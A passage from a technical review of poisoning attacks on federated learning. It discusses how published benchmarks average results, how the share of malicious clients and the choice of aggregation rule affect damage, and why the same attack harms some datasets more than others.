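Accuracy doesn't have this problem because it stays between 0% and 100%. A model with undefined outputs may label every image with the same class, which gives 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Researchers can keep such runs in the accuracy average and separately report how many diverged. They should decide how to treat diverged runs before looking at the results, and apply the same rule to clean runs, since training without an attack can also diverge if the step size is too large.

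Missing results can distort a comparison even if the attack did not cause them. Zhang and colleagues put a dash where a defence stopped with a running error, which they attribute to poorly adapted settings. On CIFAR-10, DeepSight, a defence that groups similar updates to find suspicious ones, averages 52.9% accuracy under model poisoning. That average covers three results, while most other defences have four. Counting the missing result as 10% would lower it to 42.2%.

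### Averaging over rounds and over runs

A researcher can average the damage over the last rounds of each run and then over runs. In some tests, Tolpegin and colleagues averaged recall over the last 125 rounds of each run, then over three runs of each setting.

Averaging over rounds reduces the effect of the last draw. If recall varied independently between rounds, averaging ten rounds of a single run would cut the standard deviation for dogs from 7.7 points to 2.4. But each round starts from the model the previous one produced, so neighbouring rounds are not independent and the real reduction is probably smaller. Averaging over rounds also doesn't measure how the results would change with different malicious clients or initial parameters.

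The standard error must therefore be based on the number of runs, regardless of how many rounds are averaged in each. Suppose the typical drop has a standard deviation of 4 points across runs, and the rounds within each run vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. For three runs of 125 rounds, the standard error of the mean is about 2.4 points. Treating all 375 values as independent gives about 0.6 points, which makes the result look four times as precise as it is.

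For the same reason, a small spread within each run is weak evidence that the spread between runs is also small. If the damage stays at 2 points throughout one run and at 60 throughout another, the BDV of Chen and colleagues is zero for both.

Averaging over runs first or over rounds first gives the same plain mean when every run has the same number of rounds, but the order matters for a measure based on the best round. Suppose one run has accuracies of 80% and 60% in two rounds and another has 60% and 80%. The best accuracy is 80% in each run, so the mean of the best accuracies is also 80%. Averaging the two curves first gives 70% in both rounds, so the best accuracy is 70%. Papers that report a best accuracy should state whether the best round was chosen before or after averaging over runs.

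### The average attack and the worst attack

Benchmarks often test an aggregation rule against several attacks and average the results. Suppose rule A keeps 80% accuracy against three attacks but falls to 20% against a fourth, while rule B keeps 62% against all four. Rule A has the higher average, 65% compared with 62%. But an attacker who knows the server uses rule A will choose the fourth attack.

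González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, a software library for testing robust aggregation, report the worst case instead. For each attack they record the highest test accuracy during training, and then take the lowest of these values:

worst-case accuracy = min over attacks of (max over rounds of aₜ)

They consider the worst case important because a rule may do well against the attacks it was designed for and badly against others. In one of their examples, with 10 honest and 2 malicious clients and very uneven data, the trimmed mean did well against an attack that hides small changes within the normal spread of honest updates, but much worse against the other two attacks they tried.

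The result is the worst case only among the attacks tested, so a weak set of attacks makes a rule look strong. Because the measure uses the best round, it can also miss damage that begins late in training.

Random variation makes the worst case look worse than it is. Suppose eight attacks are equally harmful and each average has a standard error of 2 points. The lowest of the eight averages will typically be about 2.8 points below the true accuracy. Running the apparent worst attack again with new seeds gives an estimate without this bias.

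Averaging over seeds should also come before picking the worst attack. Suppose attack A leaves accuracy at 60% in one run and 80% in the next, while attack B leaves it at 80% and then 60%. Each attack averages 70%. Picking the worse attack separately in each run gives 60%, but an attacker could achieve that only by knowing in advance which attack would do more damage in each run.

Averages over attacks also depend on which cases they include. Zhang and colleagues' averages for aggregation rules under model poisoning seem to include the run without an attack. On MNIST with IID data and FedSGD, the mean of those averages across 18 rules, including the plain mean, is 77.9%. Their separate table of attacks gives a mean accuracy of 75.5% across the eight attacks. Adding the no-attack accuracy of 96.9% as a ninth case brings the mean to 77.9%.

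Averaging over aggregation rules can hide a collapse, just as averaging over runs can. In the same setting, sign-flipping left a mean accuracy of 51.5% across the 18 rules. That mean could result from every rule losing about half its accuracy, or from about half the rules resisting the attack while the others fell to 10%, and someone choosing a rule would need to know which.

### How many repeats benchmarks use

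Recent benchmarks cover many combinations of attack and defence, but often include little detail about repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues tested 2,040 settings without stating how many runs or seeds they used for each. Chen and colleagues do not give a number either, although they criticise other papers for relying on a single round. The example configuration in *ByzFL* uses three seeds.

*Blades* reports about 1,500 trials, but readers cannot tell from that total alone how often each experiment was repeated. The trials cover six aggregation rules, six attacks and three datasets, and they also vary other settings, such as how uneven the data is.

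Critics too have given little attention to the number of repeats. Khan and colleagues identified six common pitfalls in 50 defence papers, and too few repeated runs was not among them. The six concern the choice of dataset, data distribution, training algorithm, deployment setting, attack and measure.

The computation required is one likely reason. The *ByzFL* example combines four numbers of malicious clients, three levels of unevenness, two aggregation rules and two attacks. These give 48 settings, which take 144 training runs with three seeds per setting and 480 with ten. Running each of Zhang and colleagues' settings ten times would take 20,400 training runs.

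A benchmark with one run per setting can still show large differences, because averaging over many settings also reduces random variation. It is less reliable for ranking attacks with similar results. Zhang and colleagues name three attacks as the most effective model poisoning attacks on MNIST, with average accuracies between 56.4% and 57.6%. They do not include sign-flipping, which averaged 57.9%.

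Each of these figures averages 72 results, from 18 rules in four settings. If every result came from one independent run with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two attacks would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The 0.3-point gap between sign-flipping and the nearest of the three would then be too small to rank the two.

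## How the share of malicious clients and the aggregation rule change the damage

Many poisoning experiments give the attacker at least a fifth of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the damage when the attacker controls one client in a thousand or one in ten thousand, which they argue is the most an attacker could manage in a large deployment. Their 2022 study remains the main source of measurements at such small shares. They concluded that training with the plain mean still reaches high accuracy and, on stronger evidence, that a rule as simple as norm bounding removes nearly all the remaining damage.

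### Damage at small shares

The study used three datasets and gave the clients uneven data in each.

| Dataset | Task | Clients | Selected per round | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 34,000 | 50 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs, 10 classes | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 |
| Purchase | Shopping records, 100 classes | 5,000 | 25 | 500 |

FEMNIST has only 3,400 writers, so Shejwalkar and colleagues split each writer's images among ten clients.

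The label-flipping clients trained on far more data than honest ones. On FEMNIST, each had 20,000 images, about 1,000 times as many as a typical client. The model poisoners had no limit on the length of their updates, so their choice of method made no difference against the plain mean. The next table shows accuracy with the plain mean, as reported in the paper's introduction.

| Dataset | No attack | Label-flipping, 0.1% malicious | Model poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
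|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% (2.0 points lower) | 73.4% (10.0 points lower) |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% (1.5 points lower) | 82.9% (3.7 points lower) |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% (0.1 points lower) | 76.4% (9.0 points lower) |

On these figures, model poisoning did more damage than label-flipping with a tenth as many clients.

The paper's results section reports different drops for FEMNIST, about 5 points for label-flipping and about 2 for model poisoning, from a clean accuracy of 82.3%. The latest version of the paper by Shejwalkar and colleagues keeps both pairs of figures. Shejwalkar's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, repeats the second pair in its results chapter. The different clean accuracies suggest that the two pairs come from different runs.

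For label-flipping, the smaller drop fits better with the negligible damage that Shejwalkar and colleagues found when they varied the amount of flipped data. For model poisoning, a single run could plausibly produce either figure, because the result depends heavily on when the server first selects a malicious client.

### How often a malicious client takes part

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the small drops to random selection. When few clients are malicious, most rounds include none of them. If the server selects n clients from a large population, the chance that at least one is malicious is about

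1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

where β is the attacker's share of all clients. With 1 malicious client in 1,000 and 25 selected, the chance is 2.5%. The table gives the odds for two of the datasets. The "first round" columns show when a malicious client would first take part, on average.

| Share of all clients | CIFAR-10: rounds with an attacker | CIFAR-10: first round | FEMNIST: rounds with an attacker | FEMNIST: first round |
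|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | – | – | 0.4% | 227 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 40 | 4.9% | 20 |
| 1% | 22% | 4 | 40% | 3 |
| 10% | 93% | 1 | 99.5% | 1 |

The first row has no entry for CIFAR-10 because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. Shejwalkar and colleagues do not explain how they simulated this share. They may have made each selected client malicious with probability 0.01%, which would put an attacker in two or three of the 1,000 rounds on average.

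On FEMNIST, a share of 0.01% means three malicious clients. The server has a 36% chance of selecting at least one of them in the first 100 rounds, and an 11% chance of selecting none in all 500. Accuracy drops of 2 and 10 points are both plausible because an early selection could ruin a model that has barely begun to learn, while a late one would leave the model's best accuracy almost unchanged.

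With the plain mean, a single update of unlimited length is enough to stop the model from learning. If 0.1% of clients were malicious, the CIFAR-10 model would therefore have only about 40 of its 1,000 rounds to learn in. The claim that the plain mean copes with model poisoning may hold at 0.01%, but it is unlikely to hold at 0.1%.

It also depends on short runs and small selections. Over 5,000 rounds instead of 500, at least one of three malicious clients among 34,000 would almost certainly take part. Large deployments can select as many as 5,000 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients were malicious, 39% of rounds that size would include at least one of them.

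Random selection matters much less when the attacker leaves its updates unscaled. Malicious clients then take part rarely, but each has more weight when it does. One client among 25 contributes 4% of a round's updates, which is 40 times its share of a population of 1,000. Over a whole run, these two effects cancel out. By the formula for sign-flipping, and under the same assumption of similar data, training keeps an average of

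1 − β(1 + λ)

of its honest progress. With β = 0.1% and λ = 1, that is 99.8%, so the attack costs the equivalent of one round in 500. It is weak because the attacker has so few clients, and on average it would be just as weak if every client took part in every round.

The experiments fit this account. Shejwalkar and colleagues made 1% of clients malicious and varied the number of clients the server selected per round from 10 to 70 on FEMNIST and from 10 to 40 on CIFAR-10. They saw no noticeable effect on the damage, except that model poisoning against the plain mean did more harm when the server selected more clients.

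### What robust rules change

The study also tested norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues plotted most of their results for larger shares of malicious clients without printing the values, so the table below combines their printed numbers and descriptions with two entries calculated from the participation odds.

| Share of all clients | Plain mean, label-flipping | Plain mean, model poisoning | The three robust rules |
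|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Very small drop | 3.7 to 10 points (or about 2 on FEMNIST) | At most 1 point |
| 0.1% | 0.1 to 2 points (or about 5 on FEMNIST) | Learning stops around round 20 to 40 (calculated) | At most 1 point for label-flipping |
| 1% | Negligible, even with 1,000 times the usual data | Large drop | Under 1 point in most settings |
| 10% | Negligible with realistic amounts of data | Learning stops almost at once (calculated) | Some attacks do substantial damage |

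Robust aggregation rules make the greatest difference against model poisoning. When 1% of clients are malicious, the plain mean fails, while limiting the length of each update keeps the drop in accuracy below one percentage point in most settings.

When 10% of clients were malicious, the aggregation rules with the strongest theoretical guarantees did no better than norm bounding. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean tolerate up to 25% malicious clients in theory, but on FEMNIST the model lost more accuracy with the trimmed mean than with norm bounding. On CIFAR-10 the losses were about equal. The guarantees limit the error in the combined update, but a model can still lose a lot of accuracy within that limit.

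The damage from a slow attack might not show in a run of 500 or 1,000 rounds, so Shejwalkar and colleagues also trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious. They used their strongest model poisoning attack against each aggregation rule, which for the trimmed mean was projected gradient ascent, the length-limited version of gradient ascent described earlier. An attacker would take part in about 125 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 244 on FEMNIST.

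Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and the model's accuracy kept rising. Under norm bounding, accuracy fell by less than 5 points. One likely reason is that a fixed limit does not shrink with the honest updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues count this as evidence of robustness, but a drop close to 5 points would be as large as some of the losses they describe elsewhere as valuable to a competitor.

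Norm bounding also takes much less computation, because it measures each update's norm only once. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, so with 5,000 clients in a round it needs about 12.5 million comparisons, each over all the model's parameters.

Attacks adapted to a particular defence generally do more damage than sign-flipping, gradient ascent or label-flipping. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) reports adapted attacks that reduced accuracy 1.5 to 60 times as much as the strongest earlier attacks.

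### How many clients could an attacker control?

How much these results matter in practice depends on the share of clients an attacker could control. Shejwalkar and colleagues surveyed earlier work on untargeted attacks and found that experiments typically had 50 to 100 clients, all selected in every round, with 20% to 50% of them malicious. Large shares are still common. Khan and colleagues used 20% in their 2025 study, and in the 2026 work on compression footprints, 9 of 25 clients (36%) were malicious.

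Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such shares implausible for a large deployment. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. They price a cheap phone at about $25, so the hardware alone would cost over $6 billion. An attacker could instead rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or compromise a popular app, but would still have to evade malware scanners and checks that a device is genuine.

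Running the attack also costs money, because engineers would have to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Attackers with that much access to other people's phones could make money more directly through bank fraud, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control a double-digit percentage of clients, but could probably also control the server, which would make poisoning through clients unnecessary.

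On this basis, Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that at most about 0.01% of clients could be compromised for model poisoning, and about 0.1% for data poisoning, which does not require breaking into the device. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, including a Google workshop, rather than from counts of compromised clients. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they had unusual knowledge of real deployments, but their employer also runs one.

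Even the lower limit could be feasible for an attacker. For Gboard, 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at $25 each. A smaller service would be far cheaper to attack, since 0.01% of a million clients is only 100 phones and 10% is 100,000.

Critics such as Xie, Fang and Gong (2024; conference version 2025), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, reply that an attacker can register fake clients instead of breaking into anyone's phone, for example by running many simulated Android phones on a laptop. The server sends these clients the global model as it would any others, and the attacker can return whatever updates it likes. In one experiment in the paper's supplement, the number of fake clients is 20% of the number of genuine ones, or about 17% of all clients.

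Shejwalkar and colleagues anticipated this reply. They assume that a production system can keep out fake accounts, and argue that a provider who finds millions of them should fix its identity checks before using federated learning. They cite a 2019 news report that Facebook had shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts that year. The report shows that a large company can remove billions of fake accounts, but also that people can create that many.

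Neither side measured how many fake clients a real federated system would accept. The number probably varies a great deal, since a keyboard app that requires proof of a genuine device is harder to flood than a service that anyone can join with an email address. The number an attacker needs also depends on the system's size. A 17% share would take about 200 million fake clients against a billion genuine ones, but only about 2,000 against 10,000.

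Chen and colleagues (2026) agree that shares of 20% to 50% are unrealistic, but they treat 1% to 10% as practical, which is between 10 and 1,000 times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest. The simulations in the 2026 study have only 100 clients, so the smallest possible malicious share is 1%.

Chen and colleagues also object to experiments that fix the number of malicious clients in each round. Suppose the server selects 10 of 100 clients at random and the attacker wants at least four malicious ones in a round with 99% probability. They calculate that the attacker must control at least 71 clients. (The exact number is 69, because the server cannot select the same client twice in a round.) An experiment that places four malicious clients among the ten in every round therefore assumes an attacker who controls far more than 40% of all clients.

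Another of their examples is less convincing. They put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.001% if the server selects a tenth of the clients each round, but that is the chance that one particular client is selected all five times. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that at least one of them takes part in each of the five rounds is about 13%.

Chen and colleagues compared 14 federated learning platforms and found that 11 offered no explicit protection against poisoning. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, included Krum or a related rule. The plain-mean results are therefore the relevant ones for most of these platforms.

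An attacker needs far fewer clients to reach a given share in cross-silo training than in training across millions of phones. If 50 hospitals train a model together, one dishonest hospital is 2% of the clients and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is unlikely in this setting because the organisations have contracts with one another and maintain their software professionally. They tested a weaker threat, in which some of the people who supply data to the organisations provide mislabelled examples. This had a negligible effect even with the plain mean, whether the hostile users were spread across all the organisations or concentrated in a few.

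### When the plain mean beats a robust rule

A robust rule can also increase the damage. Peng, Li and Ling proved in 2024 that the plain mean can withstand label-flipping better than robust rules when clients' data is very uneven. Their first paper assumed that each client computes its gradient on all its data. An extended version with Vlaski also covers clients that use random samples of their data.

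The trimmed mean shows how this can happen. Suppose each of ten clients holds one digit, and consider a weight that links the score for "5" to a pixel that only 5s use. The client with the 5s sends +0.9 for this weight. The pixel is blank in the other nine clients' images, so they send 0. The plain mean is +0.09, and the model learns that the pixel indicates a 5. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which gives 0. This discards the only value with information about the weight, even though it came from an honest client.

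Two distances determine which rule does better. Let ξ be the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient, so that ξ is large when data is uneven. Let A be the largest distance between a label-flipping client's gradient and the same average. If β is the share of malicious clients, Peng and colleagues show that the error that remains after long training is at most of the order of

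plain mean: β²A²

robust rule: ρ²ξ²

Here "error" means the average squared length of the honest clients' gradient, which would be zero if training reached an optimum. The number ρ is the furthest a rule's result can stray from the honest average, as a multiple of ξ. Each robust rule has its own ρ, but when the share of malicious clients is below a third, ρ can't be smaller than β/(1 − 2β).

The plain mean therefore has the lower limit on its error whenever βA is less than ρξ. Against the best possible robust rule, this condition becomes

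A < ξ/(1 − 2β)

With one malicious client in ten, the plain mean has the advantage if the flipped gradient's distance from the average (A) is less than 1.25 times the distance of the honest gradient farthest from it (ξ). When all clients have similar data, ξ is small and the condition fails. When each client holds a single class, honest gradients are so far apart that a flipped one is no more unusual than the rest. In experiments with such data, A and ξ were close.

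The next table shows the limits, in multiples of ξ², as β grows and A equals ξ. FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the average, while centred clipping caps each update's distance from a reference point.

| Rule | Limit on the error | 10% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | β² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | β²/(1 − 2β)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | β²/(1 − 3β)² | 0.020 | 9 |
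| Centred clipping | β | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so small differences between rules mean little, and how quickly each limit grows is more informative. The limit for the trimmed mean becomes infinite as the share of malicious clients approaches a half, and the limit for FABA does so at a third. The plain mean has no share at which this happens. Peng and colleagues proved that no rule can do better than the order of β²ξ² in this setting unless the malicious clients are identified beforehand.

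They tested the theory with ten clients, one of which flipped its labels. The results changed with how the data was divided:

| Division of the data | Linear classifier on MNIST | Neural network on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix for every client | Plain mean clearly worst | Most rules close to the clean run |
| Moderately uneven | FABA and LFighter best | Plain mean, FABA and LFighter best; trimmed mean worst |
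| One class per client | Plain mean best | Plain mean best; trimmed mean fails |

LFighter is designed specifically to defend against label-flipping. It groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser groups, which works well only when honest clients resemble one another.

With one class per client, every aggregation rule gave lower accuracy than the run without an attack. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because no honest client holds images of the malicious client's class. If the ten classes are equally common, even a perfect rule would lose about ten percentage points. The plain mean's advantage comes from preserving accuracy on the other nine classes.

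Giving each client only one class is an extreme split, and when the data was moderately uneven, the plain mean did no better than the best robust rules. The proof also assumes that each client sends one gradient or momentum vector per round, so it does not cover FedAvg, where clients take many local steps per round.

The more important restriction is that A must be limited. It was limited in the label-flipping experiments, but it need not be under model poisoning. A server that uses the plain mean because the mean resists label-flipping still has no defence against one client that multiplies its reversed update by a million.

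## Why the same attack does more damage on some datasets

An attack can do far more damage on one dataset than on another, even with the same share of malicious clients and the same aggregation rule. Tolpegin and colleagues tested label-flipping with 30% of clients malicious. Recall for dogs fell to 19.7% when these clients relabelled dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, while recall for coats fell to 58.2% when they relabelled coats as shirts in Fashion-MNIST.

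Part of that gap existed before the attack. Clean recall, inferred from the paper's figures, was about 69% for dogs in CIFAR-10 and 87% for coats in Fashion-MNIST, so the attack lowered recall by 49.5 and 28.7 points respectively. These drops differ by only about 21 points, compared with the 38.5-point gap between the two recalls after the attack.

### Differences between pairs of classes

Each dataset had three relabellings, chosen to include a pair of classes the clean model often confused, a pair it rarely confused, and one in between. The third column below shows how many of the 1,000 test images in the first class the clean model misclassified as the second.

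| Dataset | Relabelling | Confused without an attack | Recall lost, 30% malicious | Recall lost, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Airplane as bird | 16 | 48.3 points | 70.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Automobile as truck | 56 | 36.3 points | 54.7 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Dog as cat | 200 | 49.5 points | 69.2 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trouser as dress | 18 | 40.3 points | 42.0 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | Coat as shirt | 51 | 28.7 points | 58.9 points |
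| Fashion-MNIST | Shirt as T-shirt | 118 | 19.9 points | 43.4 points |

With 30% of clients malicious, the average recall loss was 45 points on CIFAR-10 and 30 on Fashion-MNIST. However, the trouser class in Fashion-MNIST lost more recall than the automobile class in CIFAR-10.

Tolpegin and colleagues found no reliable link between how often a clean model confuses two classes and how effective an attack on that pair is. The clean model mistook dogs for cats about 12 times as often as it mistook airplanes for birds, yet the airplane attack was the most effective in four of the six comparisons they count. This is probably because a class the model already confuses has less recall to lose. The dog class had only 69 points of recall, and it lost all of them when 40% of clients were malicious.

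Which of the two datasets shows more damage also depends on the measure, because a malicious client in the final round did more damage on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The networks also differed, with six convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 and two for Fashion-MNIST.

### When MNIST loses more than CIFAR-10

FLPoison, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers 15 attacks and 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both even and uneven data. The table shows its sign-flipping results, averaged over the aggregation rules. Each drop is relative to the benchmark's average without an attack.

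| Training | Client data | MNIST accuracy | MNIST drop | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD | Even | 51.5% | 45.4 points | 57.8% | 16.9 points |
| FedSGD | Uneven | 42.3% | 51.4 points | 44.9% | 18.1 points |
| Several local steps | Even | 81.4% | 17.1 points | 57.4% | About 17 points |
| Several local steps | Uneven | 56.6% | 34.8 points | 56.8% | About 16 points |
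| Average | | 57.9% | 37.2 points | 54.2% | 17.0 points |

On average, sign-flipping reduced accuracy more than twice as much on MNIST as on the other dataset, although MNIST is usually considered easier. When the data was evenly distributed and clients took several local steps per round, accuracy fell by about the same amount on both.

The most effective attacks also differ. The next table shows the average accuracy drop from each model poisoning attack in the benchmark.

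| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 28.6 points | 20.9 points |
| Sign-flipping | 37.2 points | 17.0 points |
| Inner product manipulation | 38.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Small changes hidden in the normal spread of updates | 37.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Changes kept within normal distances (two versions) | 34.8 and 37.8 points | 5.5 points each |
| Attack tailored to an aggregation rule | 34.2 points | 20.7 points |
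| Copying one honest client | 1.4 points | 5.7 points |

Random noise, the tailored attack and sign-flipping did the most damage on CIFAR-10, but none of them was among the three strongest attacks on MNIST. The attack that hides small changes did 37.5 points of damage on MNIST and almost none on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute its failure on CIFAR-10 to the formula that sets the size of the changes, which gave values that were too small. A better-tuned version might have worked, so this result is weak evidence that CIFAR-10 resists that kind of attack.

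Even on MNIST, the ranking of attacks changes with how the data is divided. Under FedSGD with evenly divided data, sign-flipping did the most damage. With unevenly divided data, one of the distance-limited attacks reduced average accuracy to 26.0%, compared with 42.3% under sign-flipping.

Label-flipping lowered average accuracy by only 3.6 points on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 in this benchmark. Because the attack tested was targeted, these figures are a poor guide to the damage done by the untargeted version.

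FLPoison's MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments differ in more than the dataset. FLPoison trains LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, on MNIST and the much larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The FedSGD runs last 500 rounds on MNIST and 800 on CIFAR-10. One defence, FoolsGold, has results only for MNIST, so the averages for the two datasets cover slightly different sets of aggregation rules.

### Is MNIST intrinsically robust?

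Khan and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite. They call MNIST "intrinsically robust" because the task is so simple that models trained on it withstand attacks even when the defence is poor. About 30% of the 50 defence papers they surveyed tested only on MNIST, and only 20% used FEMNIST, which was designed for federated learning.

To show the effect, they reran a tailored attack on the trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious. Under FedAvg, the attack reduced accuracy by as much as 50% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, accuracy fell only slightly, though the paper gives the drop as less than 1% in one place and as 98% to 96% in another.

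The FedSGD results are much less favourable to MNIST. They come from tests of FedRecover, a method for repairing a model after an attack, and the table shows accuracy before any repair. The tests on both datasets used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and trained the same network for 2,000 rounds.

| Dataset | No attack | Under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.2% | 64% | 11.2 points |

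MNIST lost slightly more than Fashion-MNIST here, so its robustness seems to depend on the training algorithm, not just the images. In the FLPoison results, the largest sign-flipping losses on MNIST also came under FedSGD. MNIST with FedAvg is still an easy test of a defence.

### Possible causes

Khan and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to task complexity, which they judge mainly by clean accuracy. But they train a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a single smaller network on the other three image datasets. Batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of rounds also differ between datasets. Complexity is therefore only correlated with damage in their results, and may be a proxy for several more specific causes.

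| Possible cause | How experiments have varied it under attack |
|---|---|
| Class separation | Alone, but only in linear models without federated clients |
| Number of classes | Only together with the dataset |
| Clean accuracy above chance | Only together with other factors, though a calculation can adjust for it |
| Model size | Only together with the type of model or the dataset |
| Speed of convergence | Only together with the training algorithm or the dataset |
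| Unevenness of client data | Alone, on several image datasets |
| Noise in honest clients' data | Alone, on ranking datasets |

### Class separation

Suppose a model separates two equally common classes by a single measurement. Within each class, the measurement follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model puts its boundary halfway between the centres of the two curves. An attack then moves the boundary towards one of the centres.

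| Distance between centres | Clean error | Error after a shift of 1 | Error after a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 26.1% | 48.9% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 25.0% |

With a shift of 1, the poorly separated classes lose ten points and the well-separated ones lose only one, because few examples lie near the boundary when the classes are far apart. A large enough shift still seriously damages both. This could explain why trousers, which the clean model rarely mistook for dresses, lost only 2.4 points of recall when 20% of clients were malicious but 40.3 points when 30% were.

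*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested the effect of class separation directly on linear models, with attacks aimed at chosen subgroups of the data. Subgroups were easier to attack in datasets with less separation between classes and more wrong labels. In the less separable datasets, the largest attack shown needed poisoned examples equal to only 3.5% of the training set.

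Poisoning can do much more damage on some real datasets than on others, even when the model stays the same. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on two-class tasks and added carefully designed poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data. The table shows the results of the most damaging attack they tried on each task.

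| Task | Type of data | Rise in test error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | Images | Less than 4 points |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | Images | Less than 4 points |
| Dogfish, dog or fish | Images | About 9 points |
| Enron, spam or legitimate email | Text | More than 30 points |

The attacks were also ineffective on Adult, a table of census records used to predict income. Suya and colleagues proved that, for bell-shaped data, a linear model is robust when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker has little room to choose extreme examples, as when pixel values must stay within a fixed range. These properties also largely explained the differences in robustness between the real datasets.

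Clean error was a poor predictor of the attack's damage. After the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, which are the hardest to classify, were removed, the attack still raised the error by more than 30 points.

These experiments are good evidence that the data itself can affect how much damage an attack does, but they involve no clients or rounds. Their attackers also design new examples, which is much more powerful than flipping the labels of existing ones.

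### Number of classes and distance from chance

The number of classes can't explain the differences between MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, because all three have ten. FEMNIST has 62, yet in the trimmed-mean tests by Khan and colleagues, accuracy on it fell by 16 points, far less than the largest drop on CIFAR-10. Damage didn't consistently rise or fall with the number of classes across the three datasets that Shejwalkar and colleagues used, either.

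More classes make training harder even without an attack. In a review of published results, Nguyen and colleagues found a median accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images divided into 100 classes. Because accuracy on CIFAR-100 starts lower, an attack has less of it to remove.

Clean models also beat chance by more on some datasets than on others. On average, the FLPoison models started 85 points above chance on MNIST and 61 on CIFAR-10. Sign-flipping removed 44% of that advantage on MNIST and 28% on CIFAR-10, so the different starting points account for only part of the difference in damage. They can't explain the FedAvg results of Khan and colleagues at all, because accuracy fell least on MNIST, where the clean model started furthest above chance.

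### The model

Researchers usually choose a larger model for a harder dataset, so comparing datasets often means comparing models too. The model can affect the damage even when the dataset stays the same. Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*, tested seven types of model on MNIST, varying both the share of malicious clients and the share of labels that each one flipped, from 10% to 100%.

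If 40% of clients flip 20% of their labels, 8% of all labels are wrong, the same as when 20% of clients flip 40%. These two attacks did similar damage to a support vector classifier. For several other models, the damage depended on whether the wrong labels were spread across many clients or concentrated in a few. As the attack grew, the accuracy of a simple neural network dropped sharply with ten clients but more gradually with 100.

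The experiment compares types of model, not sizes, and parts of the training also differed between types. Bhatnagar and colleagues set the number of local passes separately for each model and used a different method to combine the tree-based models. Testing the effect of size would require training small and large versions of the same network on the same data, with the same attack.

A strong defence can also hide differences between datasets and models. Nguyen and colleagues list results for the RECESS defence, whose accuracy under attack was 1 to 5 points below its clean accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST.

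### Speed of convergence

Khan and colleagues argue that fast convergence protects a model because it leaves the attacker less time. Their MNIST model reached 98% accuracy in 50 rounds with FedAvg and lost about two percentage points under attack, but it lost 12 when trained for 2,000 rounds with FedSGD. Switching algorithms also changes the number of local steps and the size and direction of honest clients' updates, so convergence speed may not be the cause of the difference.

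The FLPoison results support this explanation only on MNIST. With even data, sign-flipping cost MNIST 45 points under FedSGD and 17 with several local steps per round, but on CIFAR-10 it cost about 17 either way. (The benchmark's settings for the two algorithms differ in other respects as well.)

Differences in convergence speed between datasets don't match the differences in damage well either. Nguyen and colleagues rate convergence on FEMNIST as somewhat slower than on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell less on FEMNIST in the trimmed-mean tests. To isolate the effect of speed, an experiment would have to slow training without changing the data, the model or the number of local steps.

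### Uneven client data

The clearest evidence from federated experiments concerns how unevenly data is divided among clients. Khan and colleagues divided Fashion-MNIST in several ways while keeping the model, the trimmed mean and the share of malicious clients the same. One method sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra examples of one class, so clients in the same group have similar data. The other, based on the Dirichlet distribution, draws a random mix of classes for each client, so clients also differ in how much data they hold.

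| Method | Unevenness | No attack | Under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar clients | Low | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
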